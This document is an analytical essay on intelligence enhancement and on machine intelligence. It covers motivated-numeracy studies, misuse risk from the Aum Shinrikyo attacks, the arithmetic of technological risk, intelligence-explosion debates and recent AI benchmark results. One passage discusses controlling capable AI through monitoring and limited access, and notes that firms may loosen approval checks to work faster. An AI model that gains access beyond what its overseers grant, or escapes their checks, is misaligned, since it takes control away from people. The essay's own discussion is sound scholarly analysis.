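In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on about 1,100 American adults. In one version, people saw results from a skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More patients improved with the cream, but a larger share improved without it, 84 per cent compared with 75 per cent. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to notice this.

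Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Their answers depended on their politics, and the gap between left and right was largest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people had used their ability selectively, to reach the answer that suited their side.

Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed to confirm its most striking part, that political bias grows with numeracy. Kahan and Peters did report the same pattern in another large sample in 2017. But *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found political bias in general, without finding more of it among the most numerate. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) also found no good evidence of such an increase. According to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2023 study by Stagnaro and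 colleagues took account of concerns about earlier replications and still found no effect.

Even the original pattern might not show bias. Someone with good reasons to think gun bans work should check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, and only people who are good with numbers will find the mistake.

The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that higher intelligence would make voters more partisan or eliminate political bias. Governments might still benefit from more able voters and officials on the many questions that don't divide people by party, such as how to design a pension or test a bridge.

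### Could higher intelligence make catastrophe more likely?

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising intelligence without improving people's morals could be disastrous. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, a critical reply by the philosopher John Harris, summarizes their argument. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. As science advances, small groups or even individuals become able to kill millions with nuclear or biological weapons, and greater intelligence would speed this up. In a very large population, some people are bound to want to use such weapons.

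A tiny minority could be enough to cause a catastrophe. As a rough illustration, if one person in ten million wanted to cause one, there would be about 800 such people in the world. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of having the means, the chance that at least one of them did would be just under 1 per cent. If the means became 100 times as common, that chance would rise to about 55 per cent.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a lack of skill can limit how many people a group kills. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, but they had used a harmless strain and nobody died. Two years later they killed 13 people on the city's underground with the nerve gas sarin, but their sarin was impure and they spread it crudely. More able members might have killed far more. People with higher test scores commit fewer violent crimes on average, but this would do little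 to make a population safer if a few exceptions could do most of the damage.

Persson and Savulescu's argument applies to schools and universities as well as to drugs and genetic changes. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes them as saying that traditional methods of improving minds may by themselves soon bring us to the point where "a single satanic character could eradicate all life on Earth". If they are right, refusing to enhance anyone would only delay the danger.

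Persson and Savulescu's remedy is to make people more altruistic and fair-minded, if possible by biological means. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they say traditional moral education is probably not enough. But no drug reliably makes people more altruistic or fair-minded, and finding one would take a lot of research. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would therefore delay moral enhancement too.

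Even a very effective moral enhancement might leave too many dangerous people. If it worked on 99 per cent of the 800 people who wanted a catastrophe, eight would remain, and those who most wanted to do harm would be the least likely to volunteer. Harris complains that Persson and Savulescu seem to want cognitive enhancement to wait until moral enhancement is infallible and compulsory for everyone. Persson and Savulescu's reasoning makes it hard to accept anything less, but a government with the power to alter everyone's motives would itself be a serious danger.

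### Foresight and defence

Harris thinks that moral improvement consists largely of thinking better, because people often do harm by misjudging the consequences of what they do. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, he also argues that cognitive enhancement is our best defence against disaster. Persson and Savulescu reply that it isn't enough on its own, because a person can understand exactly what a weapon will do and still want to use it.

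Foresight helps most with disasters that nobody wants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of these gases, and the ozone layer is now recovering. If chemists had taken 20 years longer to understand the problem, the damage would have been much worse.

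Better defences also help against deliberate attacks, but many of them have to be tested and manufactured as well as designed. In January 2020 the company Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and more than a million people had died before regulators approved it. Someone releasing a dangerous virus wouldn't need to run safety trials. If more intelligence speeds up design but not testing, it could help attackers more than defenders until better testing methods or more general defences, such as cleaner indoor air, are ready.

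Defenders also have advantages. They greatly outnumber attackers, can work openly, and can get government funding. A higher average IQ would greatly increase the number of very able people, almost none of whom would want to kill anyone. The outcome depends on whether the extra defenders can prevent whole kinds of attack, as vaccination eliminated natural smallpox. If each new defence stops only one weapon, an attacker needs only to find another that works.

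### Does faster progress increase the total risk?

Whether faster progress is dangerous depends on whether risk builds up with time or with each new invention. Suppose people have to make 100 risky inventions before they reach a safe level of technology. At one invention a year, this takes 100 years. A more intelligent population might make two a year and finish in 50.

| Source of risk | Total risk at one invention a year | Total risk at two a year |
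|---|---|---|
| 0.2% each year | 18% | 10% |
| 0.2% from each invention | 18% | 18% |
| 0.2% from each invention, rising to 0.3% at the faster pace | 18% | 26% |
| 0.2% from each invention, falling to 0.1% through better foresight | 18% | 10% |

Asteroids, natural pandemics and existing nuclear weapons pose a risk every year, so reaching safety sooner reduces the total risk from them. Faster progress brings forward the risks that come with each new invention, but does not by itself change their total. That total rises if governments have less time to write rules and build defences, and falls if more intelligent people handle each invention better.

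When some risk comes with each passing year and some with each invention, doubling the pace of invention reduces the total only if haste adds less risk to each invention than the shorter wait avoids. For example, if the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, cutting the wait between inventions from a year to six months avoids 0.1 percentage points of risk, so haste must add less than that to each invention.

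The comparison also assumes that people eventually reach safety. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and no invention has yet removed the danger from them. If new technology never stops creating risks, doubling its pace doubles the number of risky inventions in any 50-year period. In the second row of the table, the risk over the next 50 years would rise from about 10 to 18 per cent.

Natural disasters alone are a weak reason to speed up progress. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that they would destroy humanity's future at about one in 10,000 per century. The case for faster progress depends much more on whether it would shorten our exposure to dangers people have already created.

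### When only some people are enhanced

Any large increase in intelligence would probably reach some people long before others. Suppose every baby born from today were more intelligent, and people worked from age 20 to 65. The first of these babies would start work in 20 years, and their generation and those after it would make up half the workforce after about 43 years. If wealthy families or a few countries had access first, the transition would take longer.

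People without an enhancement might lose out during this time. *Moral Enhancement* describes the worry that enhanced people would win the best jobs or discriminate against everyone else. Someone of average IQ who gains 15 points overtakes 34 in every 100 people. If a medical school has ten places, each one that goes to an enhanced applicant is no longer available to anyone else. If everyone gains 15 points, nobody overtakes anyone, though each family still has a reason to pay for the enhancement to avoid falling behind.

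But filling a job with a more able person can also benefit others. A more able doctor may take someone else's place at medical school and then save patients who would otherwise have died. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* reports the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that enhancement could benefit people who don't receive it, through lower prices, faster science and better protection against pandemics. These benefits are most likely to reach unenhanced people if enhanced people face competition and can't keep their discoveries to themselves.

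Experiments have also tested how well people of different ability cooperate. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) repeated their prisoner's dilemma experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, mixing high and low scorers in half of the sessions and separating them in the rest. During roughly the first half of a session, separated low scorers earned about 5.6 units less than people in mixed groups, while separated high scorers earned about 2.5 units more. Because there were equal numbers of high and low scorers, mixing them raised average earnings by about 1.5 units.

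Low scorers learned to cooperate faster in mixed groups than in separate ones. High scorers in mixed groups were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had cheated them. The high scorers' advantage from playing separately faded in the second half, while low scorers remained at a disadvantage. More able people could therefore be tempted to separate at first, even though mixing is better for the group as a whole.

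Knowing who is more intelligent can make cooperation harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024), players who were told one another's test scores cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma because high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. Publicly labelling people as enhanced might have a similar effect. The players' intelligence differed only within the ordinary human range, so a much larger gap could cause problems that didn't appear in these experiments.

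A large gap in intelligence would also make it harder to hold powerful people to account. Voters, journalists and courts can restrain officials only if they understand enough of what the officials are doing. If a small enhanced group ran a government or a central bank, its members might make better decisions but also find it easier to hide bad ones. Raising everyone's intelligence by 5 IQ points might therefore improve government more than raising a small elite's by 50, even if the elite made more discoveries.

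## What do the limits on human brains tell us about machines?

Computers don't need food, pass through a birth canal or rely on slow nerve signals. The limits that may have stopped human intelligence from rising therefore don't apply to them, and we have no reason to expect machines to stop at our level. But this doesn't show that machines far more intelligent than us would be easy to build, or that they could achieve much more than we can.

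### From brains to machines

The reasoning has four steps.

1. Human intelligence stopped rising, or rose only slowly, because further gains would have harmed our ancestors' fitness about as much as they helped it.
2. Much of the harm came from having a body. A child's brain needs a lot of food, a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and signals take longer to cross a larger brain.
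3. Computers have no such body.
4. Whatever stopped human intelligence at its present level therefore need not stop machines there.

The conclusion holds even if human intelligence hadn't reached an equilibrium. If it was still rising when civilisation began, our level is only what evolution had reached by then, so it is even less likely to be a maximum. Differences between people also support the conclusion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that the mathematician John von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person of his era, apparently without needing a brain even twice the usual size.

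How far machines could surpass human intelligence depends partly on why evolution stopped increasing it. If the biological drawbacks of extra intelligence became too great, the limit doesn't apply to machines. If the benefits shrank instead, machines may face the same limit, depending on where the benefits shrank.

Greater intelligence may no longer lead people to have more children. Von Neumann, for example, had only one. If so, that would be no evidence of a limit on machine intelligence, because people don't build computers to reproduce.

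Extra neurons may instead have stopped adding much ability. Computers could have the same problem if each added processor improves them less than the last. Or extra ability may have stopped helping people get what they wanted, because the future was too hard to predict or they lacked the necessary facts. A machine would have this problem too, because it has to deal with the same world.

A machine that can use far more resources than a brain can keep improving even if returns fall steeply. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds one unit of ability, doubling the power adds only 0.3 units, but multiplying it by a million adds 6. No animal could grow a brain a million times larger, whereas engineers have increased computing power by much more than that since the 1950s. But if ability approaches a fixed maximum, extra computing power will not take a machine past it.

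### How do computers compare with brains?

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 15 watts | up to 700 watts for one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI |
| Signal speed | at most about 120 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Steps one after another | about 100 a second | billions a second |
| Size | has to fit inside a skull | can fill a building |
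| Passing on a skill | often years of teaching | minutes or hours of copying |
| Words needed to learn language well | about 100 million by the early teens | often trillions |

Human brains run on only about 15 watts, but that efficiency matters much less for a computer than it did for a forager. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power would need 15 kilowatts, which would cost about $36 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A person whose brain used that much power would have to eat about 300,000 kilocalories a day. The machine's chips would cost much more than its electricity, but a company can weigh that expense against its profits, while a forager who ran short of food could die.

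Computers can also carry out much longer chains of steps. Yudkowsky cites a rule from neuroscience that a neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about 100 steps in sequence, even though billions of neurons can work at the same time. An ordinary processor from 2013 could take about 100 trillion steps in sequence in a day. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with a new sentence every five seconds, would contain about a trillion sentences.

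The practical difference in speed is smaller, because each of the computer's steps is very simple. A large language model, which learns to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, does billions of calculations for every word. Such models typically write tens of words a second, which is much faster than a person but not millions of times faster.

Signal delays hardly limit how large a computer can be. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a human brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 3,000 kilometres. But computers have physical limits too. According to Scientific American, transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, face the same trade-off between information, noise and energy as neurons. One stray atom can change how a small enough transistor behaves. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert told the magazine that evolution has to keep working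 with parts that are half a billion years old. Engineers who reach a limit can start again with a different design.

The most important difference may be that a machine's skills can be copied. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second takes just as long. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a fast connection can copy in under half an hour. Each copy still needs its own hardware to run. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking one another's work would miss errors that a thousand different people might catch.

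Brains have a clear advantage in learning from little data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, more than 100,000 times as much language as a child hears. The comparison overstates the child's advantage a little, because children also learn from sight and touch and start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. It still suggests that machines will be harder to improve where data are scarce, such as in research on a disease that only 200 people have.

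Sometimes a machine can make its own data. In 2017 the company DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But this method depends on rules that determine exactly who has won, so a computer can't use it alone to find out whether a new drug works.

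### Did the returns to intelligence fall as humans evolved?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argues that the returns to improving intelligence are probably large enough for this to happen. Writers on both sides of this question have looked for evidence about those returns in human evolution, because it is the only case we know of in which intelligence rose to our level.

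One argument starts from the speed of human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, progress should have slowed sharply. Instead, in rough outline, about 3.2 million years separate early *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. The human brain is also only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times, which is evidence against the idea that each step in intelligence always needs vastly more hardware.

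He also argues that better brain circuits must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting.

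This argument is flawed because brains can also grow when they become less of a burden. In the toy model of fitness, halving the burden of ability doubles the best level, even if its benefits never change. Better food, cooking and help with childcare probably made a large brain less of a burden for our ancestors. The brain's growth therefore shows that the benefits were still worth having, but not that they were increasing.

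Yudkowsky also cites as evidence that humans have no close rivals, whereas millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the others. He argues that if the returns to intelligence fell steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with us. But humans may have removed their rivals. Neanderthals and several other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* spread, and a species that occupies the whole planet leaves little room for another to develop its own technology. Cumulative culture could also have turned a modest difference in ability into a huge difference in power.

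Yudkowsky considers the possibility that humans gained so much over chimpanzees because they crossed a threshold, after which they could pass on knowledge and think about abstract ideas, and that no similar gain remains. He replies that humans may be only just past that threshold. They can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another, as computers can, and many never manage to learn linear algebra. He thinks it would be strange if such a young species had already passed every important threshold.

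This is a reasonable argument against treating our level as special, but it isn't evidence of how large the next gain would be. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the benefits of more thinking, or of larger brains, may have levelled off in recent evolutionary history. This is quite likely, since human brains have stayed about the same size for 300,000 years. The fossil record is good evidence that returns didn't collapse on the way up to our level, but it isn't evidence about whether they collapse above it.

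#### Evolution's difficulties may not be ours

Yudkowsky expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million people. Evolution also has trouble producing designs that work only when complete, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole design and build it. For example, evolution has produced freely rotating wheels in only a few cases, such as a molecular motor inside cells, because half a wheel is useless to an animal.

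He concludes that engineers who had built something as intelligent as *Homo erectus* would probably reach our level in much less time than they had already spent, because most of the brain's basic machinery would already exist. This is plausible if engineers build minds in roughly the order evolution did, but so far they haven't. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before they could hold a sensible conversation, and no animal has ever had that combination of abilities. So the order of human evolution is a poor guide to which step will be difficult next.

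### Why our own existence is biased evidence

Some philosophers argue that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that an observation selection effect is a problem for this argument, because the evidence we see depends on our being there to see it. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in an unimaginably large number of them, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved.

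Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. All ten people would be in such a room after heads, but only one in a hundred would be after tails. You should therefore think heads is 100 times as likely as tails. On this approach, we can't learn how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the bare fact that we did, because every evolved civilisation finds that it evolved.

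Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before looking at your room number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it would create 100 times as many people. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then makes heads and tails equally likely. Applied to evolution, the assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since far more people like us would then exist.

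Shulman and Bostrom show that someone who accepts the assumption could remain nearly certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against that view. Many people would see such strong support as a reason to doubt the assumption.

#### Octopuses and locks

Evidence from other species doesn't depend on this dispute. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, but our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. Human observers could have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect doesn't explain why they are clever. It is therefore probably not extremely hard for a simple nervous system to evolve into a fairly capable brain.

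Shulman and Bostrom warn that an octopus's way of thinking might not develop into anything like ours, however much longer it evolved. They also point out that all these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, so the first nervous system could still have evolved through extraordinary luck.

The timing of evolution gives another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explained with an analogy to picking locks. Many people each have an hour to pick five locks in a row, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some locks would normally take ten hours, and others a million years. The people who succeed spend roughly the same time on each of these hard locks, because anyone who took longer would have run out of time. They also tend to have about that much time left at the end.

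Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should remain habitable for roughly another billion. If intelligent life had required many very improbable steps, we would expect Earth to have much less habitable time left. With seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the planets where intelligent life evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one very improbable step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

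Yudkowsky doubts that even one such step occurred, since 6 million years is very short compared with the hundreds of millions that usually separate these steps in the model. If one did occur, it might have been language. Even so, language need not be hard for machines, which can learn it from text people have already written.

Repeating evolution on a computer would be much harder. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in a year would take at least 10^31 calculations a second, and perhaps as many as 10^44. Today's fastest supercomputers manage about 10^18. Shortcuts would reduce the requirement, though nobody knows by how much. Engineers have made rapid progress without repeating evolution, so the difficulty of repeating it now matters less than what machines can already do.

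### Is human-type intelligence the maximum?

In Philosophy Now, James Miles argues that evolution can't produce intelligence above the human level anywhere in the universe, and he expects any aliens to have an average IQ of about 100. He thinks apes stay below our level because cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small. In his account, language then allowed humans to form huge groups around shared ideas, after which culture took over from natural selection and nothing was left to make people more intelligent.

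Culture doesn't stop natural selection, though, and can even redirect it, as dairy farming did by favouring adults who could digest milk. Even if selection did stop favouring intelligence once culture took over, different species could have reached that stage with very different levels of ability.

Miles's argument wouldn't apply to machines in any case. It concerns the highest intelligence natural selection can produce, whereas engineers can keep improving a machine for as long as someone will pay for it. His concern about advanced AI is that machines developed through competition would lack compassion.

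### Does human power come from intelligence or from tools?

A machine might be more intelligent than any person and still be less powerful than people expect. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his claim that our environment, rather than our brains, is now the bottleneck to our intelligence. He thinks most human intelligence is in our civilisation, including its books, machines and organisations. A brilliant person born 20,000 years ago could not have built a computer, and by the same reasoning, a brilliant machine would not achieve much alone.

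*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that humans became powerful by using tools rather than through raw intelligence, and that people who worry about "superintelligence" confuse what a system can do with the power it has. A system could be excellent at planning but have no bank account, laboratory or legal authority. The paper also argues that people can control such a system in many ways, such as monitoring it, auditing it and giving it only the access a task requires.

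On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed industries gradually. He gave the continuing demand for radiologists as an example of how a technology can do part of a job without replacing the people who do it.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) takes the opposite view. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over one's surroundings. MIRI answered that this is how a human would look to a chimpanzee. It added that the civilisation of 2017 would have seemed magical to people in 1517, because it could solve problems in ways they could not have imagined.

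The comparison with 1517 supports Chollet's argument more than MIRI's. People's brains hardly changed in those 500 years, so nearly all the extra power came from knowledge, tools and institutions. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. Human techne has grown enormously with little change in human intelligence.

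The comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence for MIRI's side, since chimpanzees couldn't build a radio even in a well-equipped workshop. Both examples fit a simple model in which power is ability multiplied by tools. Improving the tools a thousandfold then makes anyone who can use them a thousand times as powerful, but does nothing for someone who can't. In this model, asking what share of our power comes from intelligence makes no more sense than asking what share of a field's area comes from its width.

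The main disagreement is about whether a very capable machine would have access to our tools. It could read our books, run our software and pay people to do physical work, so it wouldn't have to rebuild civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can refuse to give it access. But a company that lets an AI system act without approval may work faster than a competitor that checks every step, so people will often have reasons to give it more access.

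It is also unclear how formidable an opponent civilisation would be. Yudkowsky argues that comparing a machine with billions of people exaggerates what the machine would have to match. Most people are not scientists, few scientists work on any one problem, and they share ideas slowly, through speech and writing. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Chess needs no laboratory or factory, however, so his win is better evidence about thinking than about power over the world.

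### What can machines do so far?

AI systems have improved so quickly that several tests meant to last for years can no longer distinguish between the best ones. Chollet created one series of these tests, ARC-AGI. In the latest version, players explore unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released this version in March 2026, the best AI system scored about half a per cent.

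Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the foundation scored it at 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with other software, which included OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence.

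This result can support both sides of the argument about tools. The jump from 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent shows that the models themselves improved very quickly. But the same model gained another 37 points just from better software around it, much as people with the same brains can do more with better tools.

Progress in mathematics was almost as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4, a test from the research group Epoch AI, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. It also solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch concluded that the test was no longer useful for comparing the best systems. The two scores aren't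 exactly comparable, because Epoch removed or corrected many faulty problems in between.

The research group METR measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a system completes half the time. METR's January 2026 table gives about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The tasks are also mostly in software, with a clear test of success, and a system that fails half the time would be risky to rely on at work.

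These results make it very hard to argue that machines can't match people at abstract reasoning. They are weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level. A game that everyone can solve can't measure how far a machine surpasses people. The FrontierMath problems are more informative, since few if any mathematicians could solve all of them alone, but the people who wrote them already knew the answers. To find out whether greater intelligence would bring discoveries that people could not make, we have to look at what machines do outside tests.

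### More code, but not as much more software

Software is a good place to look for AI's effects, because AI systems are good at writing it and the work needs little equipment. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) developers made roughly doubled with AI. That is a large effect, but a pull request is only one step towards a finished product, and some developers may have divided their work into smaller pieces.

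AI's effect on programmers' output seems to shrink before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

The earlier model of thinking and experiments can show what kind of bottleneck would produce this pattern. Suppose that a share a of the time needed for a release goes on coding, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases would then rise by 30 per cent if

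1 / (a/2.8 + 1 − a) = 1.3

which gives a share of about 36 per cent. Even if AI made coding instant, releases would rise by only about 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what went wrong. These figures are only illustrative, since 180 per cent was the largest effect the researchers found and more coding activity is not always more progress.

Under the same model, we can't extend this result to much more capable systems. Suppose a later system speeds up coding no more than the earlier one did, but halves the time all the other work takes. The number of releases would then rise to about 2.2 times the original, instead of 1.3 times. Doing more kinds of work can therefore matter much more than doing one kind faster. A system that could run a whole project would remove many of the bottlenecks that limit a system that only writes code.

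It could not remove all of them. People have limited time to use software, so more programs need not mean more downloads. Some delays also come from laws, habits and the need to build trust. In a presentation, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, using it in products and spreading it through the economy, and recommends measuring each differently. Benchmarks measure invention, while economic statistics measure the final effect. He cites evidence that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. On his figures, this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, as we would expect if AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

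Those figures predate the latest systems, and slow adoption now doesn't rule out large effects later. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around the motors. AI may spread faster because most of it runs on computers and phones that people already have, though factories, hospitals and courts will probably take longer to change.

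### Could AI research speed itself up?

Bottlenecks matter most in AI research, because faster research would produce better AI systems, which could then speed up the research further. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if each neutron releases more than one other on average, and dies out if it releases fewer than one. Fermi's reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

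Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that a system twice as good does research twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes a year. Progress then speeds up if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it requires more. If each requires 1.5 times as much work, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. If this pattern continued forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, so some other limit would have to stop them. If each requires three times as much work, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third 27.

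Research on chips has been well below that line, with each doubling of the number of components on a chip taking about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. Research across the American economy as a whole has been well above it, with each doubling of productivity making further progress about eight times as hard. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like chip research or research in the wider economy.

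The need for experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion without making progress slow. AI researchers have to train new models to test their ideas, which takes time and scarce chips. If every doubling needed three months of training that nothing could shorten, there could be at most four doublings a year, but that would still be a 16-fold improvement. Even if Chollet is right that bottlenecks prevent runaway growth, machines could still far surpass human abilities within a few years.

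In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues examined feedback loops, but direct evidence is still limited. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of research. This is evidence that faster coding had not yet made research as a whole twice as fast, though it doesn't rule out a smaller increase. Anthropic also has an interest in how people judge its systems, so an outside measurement would be more convincing.

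We also can't tell from today's figures how the loop would behave once AI systems did most of the work. If people still do half of a project at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. If people do a tenth, the pace could rise tenfold, and if they do a hundredth, a hundredfold. Most of the possible acceleration would therefore come as machines took over the last few tasks that only people could do. While people still do many of those tasks, we would expect a modest effect whether or not a much larger one is coming.
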